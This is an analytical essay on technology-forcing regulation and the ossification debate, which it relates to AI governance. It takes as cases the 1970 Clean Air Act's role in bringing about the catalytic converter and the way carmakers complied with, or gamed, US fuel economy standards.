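# Technology-forcing regulation and the Porter hypothesis as evidence against regulatory ossification

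## What is technology-forcing regulation, and what claim is it meant to refute?

Technology-forcing regulation sets a binding requirement that commercially available technology cannot yet meet, usually with a deadline, and leaves industry to find a way to comply. The best-known example is the United States Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers until 1975 to cut two tailpipe pollutants by 90 percent. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes how the approach survived a court challenge. The power company Union Electric objected that a state could shut down a plant for missing a limit that no feasible commercial equipment could meet. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the law, ruling that states could set such limits where they needed them to reach national air quality standards.

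Most of the academic work on these rules concerns pollution. The rules also interest people outside that field because critics of regulation have long argued that binding rules keep technology from advancing, and rules that seem to have pushed it forward are the obvious counterexamples. Lawyers, companies and journalists now make the critics' argument about rules for artificial intelligence (AI), so the pollution cases have become evidence in that dispute too.

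### The ossification claim

The problem is usually called ossification, which can mean either that a binding rule locks in the techniques of its day or that rulemaking itself slows down (procedural ossification). The legal scholar Thomas McGarity gave the classic account of procedural ossification in 1992, describing American rulemaking as "increasingly rigid and burdensome" because of growing requirements for analysis and outside review. Dickinson (2026) applies both ideas to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that early regulation may lock in early designs and that the legal system may then be unable to correct the mistake.

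In its strongest form, the argument is that a regulator studies an industry, picks the best method then in use and writes it into a rule. The choice may be sensible at the time, but afterward a firm that uses the named method is safe from penalties, while a firm that wants to try something else must pay for the research and then convince the regulator that the result is lawful. Most firms therefore stop looking for better methods. A compliance business also grows up around the rule, and the people in it have reason to defend it. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" for this reason, and compare durable, technology-specific AI laws to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake." When a better method appears, somebody has to amend the rule, which runs into the problem McGarity described.

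The claim is most worrying when a rule requires a particular method, the agency is slow to update the rule, and the field changes quickly. If either of the first two conditions is missing, there would be little harm. AI changes quickly, and many agency rules take more than a year to write. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400 percent a year, and expected a capability that was expensive at the time to cost about a tenth as much within twelve months.

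Scholars disagree about how badly American rulemaking has ossified. Dickinson calls the pessimistic view dominant among administrative law scholars, but others have tried to measure the effect, and Richard Pierce published a reply in 2012 titled *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. The half of the claim about locking in techniques matters more for the history of technology forcing, because it is the half that the pollution cases can test.

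### The claim as people make it about AI

*The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made a version of the argument. It opposed rigid government standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes much further, proposing independent evaluation and government authority to block dangerous deployments.

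A more recent example concerns a California law, passed in September 2026, that creates a framework for independent organisations to test frontier models before release. In *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, Albergotti (2026) complained of "frozen-in-time fixes for fast-moving targets" and wrote that such laws become outdated almost immediately. The column came out in the same week as the law, so this claim should be treated as a prediction.

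Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) discuss at least one concrete case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have placed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Training compute was a rough proxy for capability, as most of the bill's supporters acknowledged. OpenAI's o1 models then showed how much a model could gain from extra computing while answering a question. The small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. An agency could in principle keep revising the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would be enough, because training compute becomes a less reliable guide to capability as developers find other ways to improve it.

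This is weaker support for ossification than it looks. The threshold determined which models the bill covered, not how to make them safe, and because the governor vetoed the bill, it never locked in any technique. The episode does show that a number in a statute can become outdated very quickly, which matters for a reason that *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) explains.

Coglianese and Crum extend the complaint from rules that prescribe methods to rules that set a level of performance. They argue that AI systems differ too much in design and use for uniform performance tests to work, and that the harmful outputs may be too numerous to list or too hard for an outsider to monitor. They apply this argument to general-purpose models but not to narrow products such as AI-assisted braking systems, which can take the same test as any other brakes. This is the most serious form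 of the claim for anyone who wants to cite the pollution record, because the standard defence of technology forcing is that the regulator need only set the result and can leave the method open. That defence fails if nobody can specify or measure the result.

### Kinds of rule

Much of the argument about ossification goes wrong because people use "regulation" for several different instruments. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort these instruments by whether the regulator steps in when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. Suppose, for example, that a government wants quieter leaf blowers.

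| Kind of rule | What the regulator fixes | Leaf blowers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology standard | The device or method | Every blower must carry a particular muffler |
| Best-available-technology rule | The device or method, set by the best on the market | Every blower must carry the most effective muffler on sale |
| Performance standard | A measured result, with the method left to the firm | No blower may exceed 65 decibels |
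| Market-based instrument | A price on the harm, through a tax or tradable permits | Makers pay a tax on each decibel above 55 |
| Management-based rule | The firm's own planning | Each maker must assess its noise problem, write a plan, follow it and keep records |

Food safety regulation is a familiar example of a management-based rule. Since 1996, American meat and poultry plants have had to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, set their own limits for the points where they can control those hazards, and document what they do. They need no advance approval, although inspectors can later find a plan inadequate. Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries where firms vary widely and outputs are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Crum describe AI in roughly those terms.

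Market-based instruments depend on measurement just as performance standards do. A government can't tax noise by the decibel, for example, without measuring it.

A performance standard can become a technology standard in practice if only one device can meet it, and this happens easily when regulators base the required level on a prototype they have seen. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, attribute this warning to the policy scholar Robert Leone. Lawyers often use "standard" differently, to mean a loose test such as reasonableness, as opposed to a precise rule. When Dickinson recommends standards over rules for new technology, he means that courts should apply general principles. A performance standard in the sense used here is a precise number, so it would count as a rule, which Dickinson distrusts.

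### Ends or means, and how far to reach

Technology forcing is not in the table because the table sorts rules by what they specify. Whether a rule forces technology depends instead on how far its requirements exceed what firms can already do.

A limit of 45 decibels in five years' time is technology-forcing if no blower on sale gets below 60, whereas a limit of 65 would force nothing if half the models in the shops already met it. Makers might meet the 45-decibel limit with a better muffler, an electric motor or something nobody has thought of. The government could instead require every blower to have a silent motor that exists only in a laboratory, which would also be technology-forcing but would dictate how makers cut the noise. Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction between the 1970 tailpipe limits, which set a result that carmakers could not yet achieve, and later rules for sulphur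 from power plants, which they read as pushing firms towards one particular device that still needed improvement.

A rule that drove innovation could have done so because it left the choice of method open, because its demand was severe, or for both reasons. Evidence from rules that set a distant result and leave the method open contradicts the broad claim that binding rules as such hold technology in place, which is the claim now made about AI. It does not directly contradict the classic ossification claim, which is about rules that name a method already in use.

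### Invention, adoption and diffusion

"Innovation" can mean invention, which is the first working version of a new technique, adoption, which is a firm's decision to use it, or diffusion, which is its spread through an industry. A rule can help with one of these and hinder another.

Best-available-technology rules show this most clearly. Lee and colleagues argue that firms have little financial reason to invest in beating the current best device, even though the rules should in theory improve as the technology does. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a literature review for policymakers, similarly concludes that such rules may spread the best existing technology without encouraging anyone to improve on it. Hart's example is American regulation of water pollution from chlorine in papermaking in the 1990s. If all mills have to buy the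 same equipment, they can all add the cost to their prices, and none gains by looking for something cheaper.

For invention, that is ossification or close to it. But it may still have greatly improved the rivers downstream, because a good technique used in every plant can do more than a better one used in a single plant. Grandfathering, which exempts existing plants or products from a rule that binds new ones, instead slows diffusion, because the old technique stays in use wherever the exemption applies. Hart adds that it also discourages invention, since a chemical company with an exempt product has little reason to develop a safer one.

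The distinction also affects what the evidence can prove. Lee and colleagues count patent applications for emission controls, which are a reasonable guide to invention but a poor guide to what firms fitted to cars. Sales figures are better for tracking what firms fitted, but they are a poor measure of invention.

### The Porter hypothesis

The history of technology forcing overlaps with a better-known idea, the Porter hypothesis. In the 1990s, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued that well-designed environmental regulation spurs innovation that can offset part or all of the regulation's cost. Economists usually divide the hypothesis into three versions. The weak version is that regulation spurs innovation. The narrow version is that flexible regulation does so better than prescriptive regulation. The strong version is that the innovation more than pays for compliance.

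The weak version of the Porter hypothesis directly contradicts the claim that binding rules stop firms from looking for new methods. The narrow version is largely compatible with the ossification claim, at least for technology standards, since it also predicts that prescriptive rules will perform worse. The strong version is about money. A rule could completely change technique at great expense to everyone involved, in which case both the strong version and the ossification claim would be false. Evidence that regulation is costly therefore does not show that it freezes technology.

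### What would count as counterevidence

For a case to tell against the ossification claim, three things need to be true of it.

1. The technique changed. Firms came to use a different method, in the field and at scale.
2. It changed because of the rule.
3. The rule did not then block the next technique.

Evidence of technological change has to come from what firms did. A rise in patents or a successful demonstration is encouraging, but firms can also comply only on paper, for instance by redesigning a product so that it falls into a category with looser limits. If a government abandons a target that industry could not reach, the rule has failed as policy, which counts against technology forcing. It doesn't support the ossification claim, because the rule did not lock existing technology in place.

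It is harder to show that a rule caused a new technique, because that requires judging what would have happened without the rule. Fuel prices, foreign competition and existing research can all lead to a new technique at about the time a rule takes effect. Knowing what firms were doing before the rule, and what happened in places without one, helps with this judgement. Johnson raises the problem for the car industry and concludes that American carmakers probably would not have begun work on emissions without regulation.

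People who cite the success stories tend to skip the last condition. A rule can drive out an old device, make its replacement standard, and then protect that replacement for decades, which only moves the point at which technology stops. But a device's survival does not prove that a rule is protecting it. Johnson describes engineers developing antilock brakes in the 1960s who assumed they could not change anything that would require drivers to alter their habits. That limit came from the design of the existing car, not from regulation, and is an example of what historians call path dependence, in which early designs constrain later ones. To blame a rule for blocking a better method, one would want to show that the method existed, that firms would otherwise have used it, and that the rule made it unlawful or pointless to adopt.

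Even a case that meets all three conditions refutes only the claim that binding rules always lock in old techniques. Most critics make the weaker claim that rules tend to do so, and Dickinson writes only that premature regulation "may" have this effect. One celebrated success is weak evidence against a tendency, particularly when people remember the case because it succeeded.

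## Did the 1970 Clean Air Act bring about the catalytic converter?

Since the 1980s almost every new car sold in the United States has had a catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that turns most harmful gases into harmless ones. No mass-produced car had one before the 1975 models. Emission control clearly changed in practice and on a large scale, but it is less clear that the 1970 Clean Air Act caused the change, or that it left room for something better afterwards.

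### The limits and the test

The U.S. Congress wrote the emission targets into *Public Law 91-604* (1970) instead of leaving them to an agency. The law required 1975 models to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The 1976 models also had to emit 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars. The resulting limits, in grams per mile, were 0.41 for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A company that sold cars without a certificate from the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car, which was more than most new cars cost.

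The 90 percent figure was as much political as technical. Tao, Garnsey and colleagues (2009), in *Innovation as Response to Emissions Legislation*, describe a bidding war in which President Nixon proposed it as a research goal for 1980 and Senator Edmund Muskie responded by making it a legal requirement for 1975.

To get a certificate, a maker had to put sample cars through a set driving cycle, starting with a cold engine. The limits applied for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. The procedure took a reading at 4,000 miles, by which point a new engine has settled down, and scaled it up to allow for wear:

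emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

Engineers know exactly what a fixed test requires, and Volkswagen exploited this decades later with its defeat device. In the 1970s the argument was about the deterioration factor, the estimate of how much a car's emissions would rise over 50,000 miles, because hardly anyone had driven a car with a converter that far.

### How a converter works

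A catalyst speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. In an oxidation converter, hot exhaust passes over a thin layer of platinum or a related metal, where carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The metal sits on a porous alumina coating, which gives it a very large surface area. The coating covers either loose pellets or a single ceramic honeycomb.

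Lead ruins catalytic converters. Refiners at the time added lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and the lead compounds in the exhaust coat the metal catalyst inside the converter until the gases can no longer reach it.

Nitrogen oxides need the opposite treatment, because the converter has to remove their oxygen to leave plain nitrogen. A three-way converter uses a second metal, rhodium, to do this while it oxidises the other two pollutants, but it works well only if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one part of fuel. According to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US transport department, the converter stops removing nitrogen oxides if there is slightly too much air, and stops removing hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide if there is slightly too much fuel. An ordinary carburettor can't hold the mixture that steadily, so engineers used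 a feedback loop, in which a sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust and a small computer keeps correcting the fuel supply.

### Catalysts before 1970

The basic idea of the catalytic converter was nearly twenty years old when Congress acted. Eugene Houdry, a French engineer known for his work in oil refining, developed converters for exhaust fumes in the 1950s, but leaded petrol ruined them. In 1957 researchers working for the carmakers' joint committee reported that oxidation catalysts were the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons. They warned against expecting converters on cars soon, and thought that looking for a catalyst that tolerated lead was more practical than removing lead from petrol.

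California then ran something close to an experiment. In 1963 its legislature authorised the state to require exhaust controls on new cars within a year of certifying that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any until the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them oxidation catalysts from chemical companies and their partners. Two months later the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models after all, none of which used a catalyst. They adjusted the ignition timing and the fuel mixture, and all but Chrysler added an air pump. According to Dexter, only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the outsiders' devices.

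The catalytic converter existed before the 1970 Act, and California had certified it against a weaker limit. Carmakers passed it over because they could meet that limit by adjusting the engine. Equitable Growth (2016) states the common view that the Act set limits for which no technology existed. This is true of the full requirement, since nobody had shown that a car could cut emissions by 90 percent and keep doing so for 50,000 miles.

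### Suppliers against carmakers

According to Lee and colleagues, car executives including Ford's Lee Iacocca warned that the 90 percent cut required by the 1970 limits "could prevent continued production of automobiles." Carmakers also had some reason to resist together. Tao and colleagues point out that the government could hardly shut down the whole American industry if every company missed the deadline, but a company that missed it alone might well face penalties.

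The suppliers had no reason to go along with this, because they sold no cars and stood to win a very large new market. At EPA hearings in April 1972, the precious-metals company Engelhard testified that its converter had stayed within the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles of road testing. Ford, which was developing the device with Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that would not be on sale in 1975. Later that year Engelhard announced that a converter had lasted the full 50,000 miles. Ford repeated its objections and added that Engelhard had not followed the official driving cycle, although Ford had by then contracted to buy up to 60 percent of its converters from Engelhard. Engelhard officials accused Chrysler of dropping the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking out, but Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons.

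Other suppliers solved different parts of the problem. Early ceramic honeycombs cracked under the heat and shaking of a car exhaust, until the glassmaker Corning licensed a method of extruding them and produced a tougher version in 1972. Johnson Matthey, a British precious-metals firm, had set up a catalyst research group in 1962 but worked mainly on industrial fumes. It began working seriously on cars in 1971, after Congress had passed the Act, and filed a patent that year on a mixture of platinum and rhodium.

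Tao and colleagues call Johnson Matthey the key innovator and credit it with the first automotive converter, which can't be right given what California certified in 1964. Their account relies heavily on interviews with Gary Acres, who led the company's catalyst research. Dexter gives most of the credit to Engelhard and to Universal Oil Products, an American engineering firm that had worked on converters since 1957. Whichever firm was ahead, several were competing for the same new market, and most of them came from outside the car industry. Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) found in *Forcing technological change* that component suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s and that the carmakers gradually took over the lead.

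### The court case

The Act let EPA suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a company had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. Five companies applied, and in May 1972 EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, turned them all down. Four of them sued. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals sent the decision back to EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*.

EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Among those with the most promising type of catalyst, only one had met the limits and none had run for 50,000 miles, so EPA had forecast the results with the formula above. For Ford's cars it used a deterioration factor of about 0.8, which implied that they would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would end up at 0.24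 with EPA's factor, which is well within the limit, and at 0.75 with the Academy's, which is over it. For General Motors, EPA had no suitable test car, so it took a car without a converter and calculated how the car would perform with one of Engelhard's.

The judges accepted that EPA could rely on forecasts but objected that it had not shown its forecast to be reliable. They thought this mattered because a wrong prediction could seriously damage the economy, whereas the Academy had estimated that a year's delay would add little pollution. The judges also worried about what would happen if EPA refused a delay and then loosened the limits for everyone at the last minute. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and if it had prepared for the strict limits, it would be left selling cars that drove worse than its competitors' cars.

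The court did not order a suspension, but EPA granted one in April 1973 and set interim limits for 1975 at about half the level allowed in 1974. Dexter says EPA chose these limits to strongly encourage converter use.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. General Motors undercut them by testifying that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. By one observer's estimate, General Motors had already spent about $215 million on converters. Congress kept the interim limits. General Motors put converters on all its 1975 cars, Chrysler on 75 percent and Ford on 70 percent.

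### Engines that did not need a converter

In December 1972 EPA certified that Honda's CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits without a catalytic converter. The engine used a "stratified charge," with a fuel-rich mixture in one part of the combustion space and a much leaner one in the rest, so that the fuel burned more completely. Ford and Chrysler had both bought licences to build the engine, which made it awkward for them to argue that nobody could comply.

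Chrysler developed its own "lean-burn" engine, which used electronic spark control to run on about 18 parts of air to one of fuel. This saved fuel and cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. But the hot, complete combustion that made both engines efficient also produced nitrogen oxides, and neither engine could meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without extra equipment that might have hurt its performance. When Chrysler launched lean-burn in January 1976, it cut the planned number of cars from 200,000 to 65,000. The *New York Times* reported that some observers blamed the regulatory outlook more than technical trouble.

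### The postponements

EPA granted another delay in early 1975, this time for fear that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulphates. That danger never materialised. In June 1976, while Congress was debating whether to push the limits back to 1985, California published results for a Volvo with a three-way converter, a Bosch oxygen sensor and an Engelhard catalyst. The car met all three of the original limits, including the one for nitrogen oxides, after allowing for 50,000 miles of wear. It also used less fuel than the dirtier Volvos on sale in other states.

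Ford's chief of car engineering called California's statement "half a press release." Critics fairly pointed out that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles, that the system depended on expensive fuel injection, and that nobody had shown it would work on the larger engines most Americans drove. In August 1977 Congress compromised by postponing the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and relaxing the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0.

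The table lists the main federal limits and the Volvo result, in grams per mile. The last two rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the rest come from Dexter.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for 1970 models | 4.1 | 34 | none |
| Original limits for 1975 (nitrogen oxides 1976) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| In force for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| In force for 1977–79 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
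| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| In force from 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| In force from 1994 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

### What the patents show

The main statistical evidence comes from the patent study by Lee and colleagues, who collected 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission controls that companies filed between 1970 and 1998. They measured stringency by regulators' estimates of how much emission equipment added to the cost of a car, which were about $746 for the 90 percent cut and about $97 for the limits that began in 1994. They checked, period by period, whether patenting rose with this cost, after allowing for the general level of car patents.

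It did so in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the time Congress passed its two most demanding laws. The estimated effect was much larger in the first period. For 1978–81 the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative. The yearly count fell from the mid-1970s and stayed below fifty until the late 1980s.

This pattern fits the claim that strict limits drove invention, but it isn't enough to establish it. The data begin in 1970 and Congress passed the Act at the end of that year, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. Lee and colleagues also assumed that equipment costs stayed flat from 1970 to 1972, so their measure of stringency barely changes in the years when patenting rose sharply. Cost is also an imperfect measure of stringency, because the law looks less strict when a company finds a cheaper way to comply.

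The later fall in patenting is also hard to interpret. The 1977 amendments cannot fully explain it, because patenting was already dropping before Congress passed them. The earlier extensions may have contributed. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry had worked out the three-way converter by the mid-1970s and mainly doubted that it could perfect the system in time. If so, patenting fell partly because engineers had solved the hardest part of the problem.

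Finally, Lee and colleagues tested whether the American limits gave American firms a lead over foreign ones, as Porter would predict. They looked at six large US patent holders and controlled for the rate of foreign patenting. An American advantage appeared only in the early 1970s. It was significant only at the loosest conventional level, and it disappeared when they averaged costs over three years instead of using a single year. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), describes the lead as temporary, though it would be safer to call it tentative as well.

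### What the law added

The history is better evidence of causation than the regressions. In 1964 carmakers could choose among certified catalysts, but they could meet the limit without them and fitted none. In 1975 the limit was much stricter, and they fitted converters to most of their cars. The catalysts had improved in the meantime, but much of that improvement was a response to regulation. Engelhard began its automotive research in 1964, the year California certified its rivals' devices, and Johnson Matthey waited for the 1970 Act before committing to cars.

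Without the Act, it is hard to see who would have paid for converters. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that Phil Myers, the president of the automotive engineers' society, argued in 1970 that buyers would not choose to spend more on a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market. General Motors promised its customers better fuel economy, but the saving came from undoing engine adjustments that carmakers had made to meet earlier emission limits. Without any limits, there would have been much less fuel to save.

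The law also solved a problem that no single company could. A converter was useless without unleaded petrol, and oil companies had little reason to supply unleaded petrol for cars that did not exist. In December 1972 EPA issued a rule to make petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon generally available by July 1974. Texaco had said it did not think it could deliver anything below 0.07. This rule was closer to conventional regulation than to technology forcing, since EPA fixed the content of a product so that one particular device would work.

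The Act also contributed, less obviously, by producing information. EPA could require companies to hand over test results, and it brought suppliers and carmakers into the same hearings. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel treats these hearings and EPA's own technical assessments as producing knowledge for the companies and their suppliers as well as for the regulator. Before 1970, carmakers had been able to keep much of this kind of information to themselves. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case was settled.

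Britain had no such rule. Carmakers there resisted the converter, and Johnson Matthey developed its version for the American market. This comparison also supports the claim that the Act brought about the converter, though Britain had less of a smog problem than Los Angeles and so less reason to act.

The Act deserves less credit for the three-way system than for the first converters. Bosch had developed the fuel injection, and electronics were becoming cheap for other reasons. Volvo and Saab took the risk partly because rising wages and a strong currency were making Swedish cars expensive in America, and they needed to set their cars apart. California's limits, stricter than the federal ones, gave them a market for the system. Regulation created the demand, but these other developments explain why the system arrived in 1976 rather than several years later.

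### Was the delay a failure?

The Act failed when judged by its own deadlines. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The original nitrogen oxide limit did not take effect nationally until 1994, eighteen years late. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reaches a similar conclusion about the 1970 amendments as a whole, citing missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement tied up in court.

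The judges in the D.C. Circuit case called the one-year suspension a "safety valve" and argued that a strict rule is easier to enforce if it has a limited exception for cases where the regulator has misjudged what is possible. The 1973 suspension worked roughly this way. It came with interim limits that cut hydrocarbons by 63 percent and carbon monoxide by 56 percent from the 1970 limits. Most carmakers needed converters to meet even these easier limits, so they still had to change their technology on schedule.

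The later delays are harder to defend on those grounds. The court had insisted that its ruling gave no support for further suspensions and treated the 1976 limits as absolute, but they did not hold. In 1977 Congress loosened a limit that one car, a four-cylinder Volvo, had already met. It was reasonable to doubt that the Volvo's system would suit the whole American fleet within a year. Those doubts faded quickly, since by the 1979 and 1980 model years companies were selling six- and eight-cylinder cars with three-way converters. The relaxed limit of 1.0 was still strict enough to make carmakers adopt the three-way system. Congress mainly gave up the further cut from 1.0 to 0.4, along with several years of cleaner air. It also taught carmakers that lobbying could move a deadline, which bears on the theory of credible deadlines.

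### Did the converter become locked in?

In 1979 Dexter asked whether the success of the three-way converter had held back alternatives that might eventually have proved better, and answered only that "time will tell." The obvious candidates are the Honda and Chrysler engines, which were then used only in their makers' own cars.

The nitrogen oxide limit clearly hurt lean-burn engines. Chrysler wanted it held at 3.1 grams, and said that a freeze could create new opportunities for them. But this is weak evidence of lock-in, because Congress wanted to reduce three pollutants and the engines dealt well with only two. A performance standard should favour the method with the better overall result. The law also did not require Honda to fit a converter while its engine could pass the test.

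A stronger argument is that a deadline of four or five years discourages work on completely new engines, which take longer to design and tool up for. The D.C. Circuit noted that many experts thought the piston engine itself was the problem, and that Congress had expected the Act to push companies into studying new kinds of engine. Instead, companies put most of their work into devices that cleaned up the exhaust of the engine they already made, in which they had invested billions. Lee and colleagues describe the converter as the radical option, since carmakers had preferred to adjust their engines. Although it was radical as exhaust equipment, it allowed the rest of the car to stay much the same.

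EPA also helped the converter in other ways. It made unleaded petrol available, allowed one replacement of the catalyst during the 50,000-mile test, and apparently decided that the short-lived oxygen sensor did not count as a major component. Each decision was sensible once converters looked like the most promising option, but together they made the rule less neutral between methods than the emission limits alone would have been.

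Still, the law did not protect any particular converter. The oxidation type became standard in 1975, but by 1982 most new American cars had the three-way type, because the limits had tightened and the older design could not remove nitrogen oxides. Cars that produce no exhaust would have passed every version of the test, although it took California's separate zero-emission mandate to push companies towards selling them. The years when the patent count stayed below fifty largely coincide with a period when federal limits did not change. Patenting picked up again in the late 1980s, around the time that California passed a stricter law in 1988 and Congress followed in 1990. This suggests that patenting had slowed more because the limits had stopped changing than because the law kept a particular device in place.

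## Did fuel economy standards produce better engines or reclassified cars?

The 1970 tailpipe limits applied to every new model, so a carmaker could not make up for a dirty car by selling a clean one. The fuel economy law that Congress passed in 1975 does let a carmaker offset an inefficient car with an efficient one, because it sets a target for the average of everything the company sells. A company can raise that average in several ways that need no new technology, and carmakers used most of them. They also developed and fitted a good deal of new technology, and recent studies credit fuel economy and carbon dioxide standards with part of it.

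### How the average works

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo, to reduce American dependence on imported oil. Each company's new cars had to average 18 miles per gallon (mpg) in 1978 and 27.5 in 1985. For later years, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) must set standards at the "maximum feasible" level after weighing what technology allows, what the industry can afford, the country's need to save energy and the effect of other federal rules. Under those instructions, NHTSA will rarely set a fully technology-forcing standard, though it can require more than companies would do on their own.

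The average is a harmonic mean, weighted by sales:

average mpg = total sales ÷ (sales of model A ÷ mpg of A + sales of model B ÷ mpg of B + …)

Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a 20-mpg car and a 40-mpg car. Driving one mile in each burns 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 gallons, so their harmonic mean is 2 ÷ 0.075, or 26.7 mpg. The ordinary average of 30 mpg overstates how far the cars go per gallon when both are driven the same distance. The harmonic mean also gives companies a stronger incentive to improve their least efficient models. Adding 5 mpg to the 20-mpg car raises the average to 30.8, while adding 5 mpg to the 40-mpg car raises it only to 27.7.

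The original penalty was $5 per car sold for every tenth of a mile per gallon that a company's average fell below the standard. The company above, with an average of 26.7 against a standard of 27.5, would owe $40 per car, a tiny fraction of the Clean Air Act's fine for selling an uncertified car. A company could therefore choose to pay the fuel economy penalty, so the standard worked partly like a tax, and the penalty limited how much anyone would spend to comply. Later changes also let companies that beat the standard sell credits to companies that missed it.

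### The light-truck class

CAFE has always had separate standards for cars and "light trucks", and the truck standards have been easier. If the company above gets its 20-mpg model counted as a light truck, its car average jumps from 26.7 to 40 mpg, even though no vehicle has changed. The truck average can rise as well. The table assumes that the company also sells the same number of 15-mpg pickups.

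| | Car average | Truck average | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-mpg model counted as a car | 26.7 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| 20-mpg model counted as a truck | 40.0 | 17.1 | 21.2 |

Both averages improve and the company's vehicles burn exactly as much fuel as before.

Something like this happened on a large scale. In *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to overhaul the programme, NHTSA says the separate standards for cars and trucks nearly ended production of station wagons, which counted as cars. Companies instead built minivans and crossovers, which counted as trucks. By the agency's figures, 68 percent of new light vehicles now meet the truck definition. It thinks that most of these can't realistically drive off road and have little value for moving cargo, and that their makers added features solely to meet the definition. Some of those features,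 such as extra height, make the vehicle heavier and increase its fuel use.

The agency was arguing for weaker standards when it wrote this, and it did not separate the effect of the rule from the effects of cheap petrol and of buyers' preference for sitting higher up. Some of the shift would probably have happened anyway. But the rule clearly encouraged reclassification, because it set an easier target for a legal category defined partly by features that a designer could add. A single standard for all passenger vehicles would have removed most of the incentive. Companies developed a new type of vehicle partly to fit the definition, so the rule did in a sense cause innovation, though not the kind that Congress wanted.

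### Targets that depend on size or weight

In the early years companies also complied by making cars smaller and lighter. This saved fuel, but NHTSA says it put people in small cars at greater risk in a crash. The agency responded by tying a car's target to its footprint, the rectangle between its four tyres. This system has applied to both cars and trucks since the 2011 model year. It gives larger cars lower mpg targets, so a company that switches to selling larger cars faces a lower overall requirement.

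Rozendaal and Vollebergh point out in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (2025) that easing fuel economy targets for bigger or heavier cars weakens the incentive to sell smaller ones. It can also reward companies for making cars bigger or heavier. The clearest evidence comes from Japan, where the target falls in steps as a car's weight rises. Suppose the target is 15 kilometres per litre below 1,500 kilograms and 13 above it. A car that weighs 1,490 kilograms and gets 14 kilometres per litre misses its target, but it would pass comfortably if the company added 20 kilograms of steel. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee looked for models bunched just above such thresholds and found that Japanese companies had made cars heavier in response to the rule.

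Carmakers can also exploit the American footprint-based targets, though less easily than Japan's weight-based ones. Enlarging a car's footprint usually requires a redesign, which is harder than adding weight. The American targets also change gradually with footprint, whereas the Japanese targets change in steps, so a few extra kilograms can qualify a car for a looser target. And footprint targets reward companies for using lighter materials, which weight-based targets discourage. NHTSA accepted a weaker incentive to build small cars in return for safer cars, which may have been a reasonable trade.

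### The laboratory and the road

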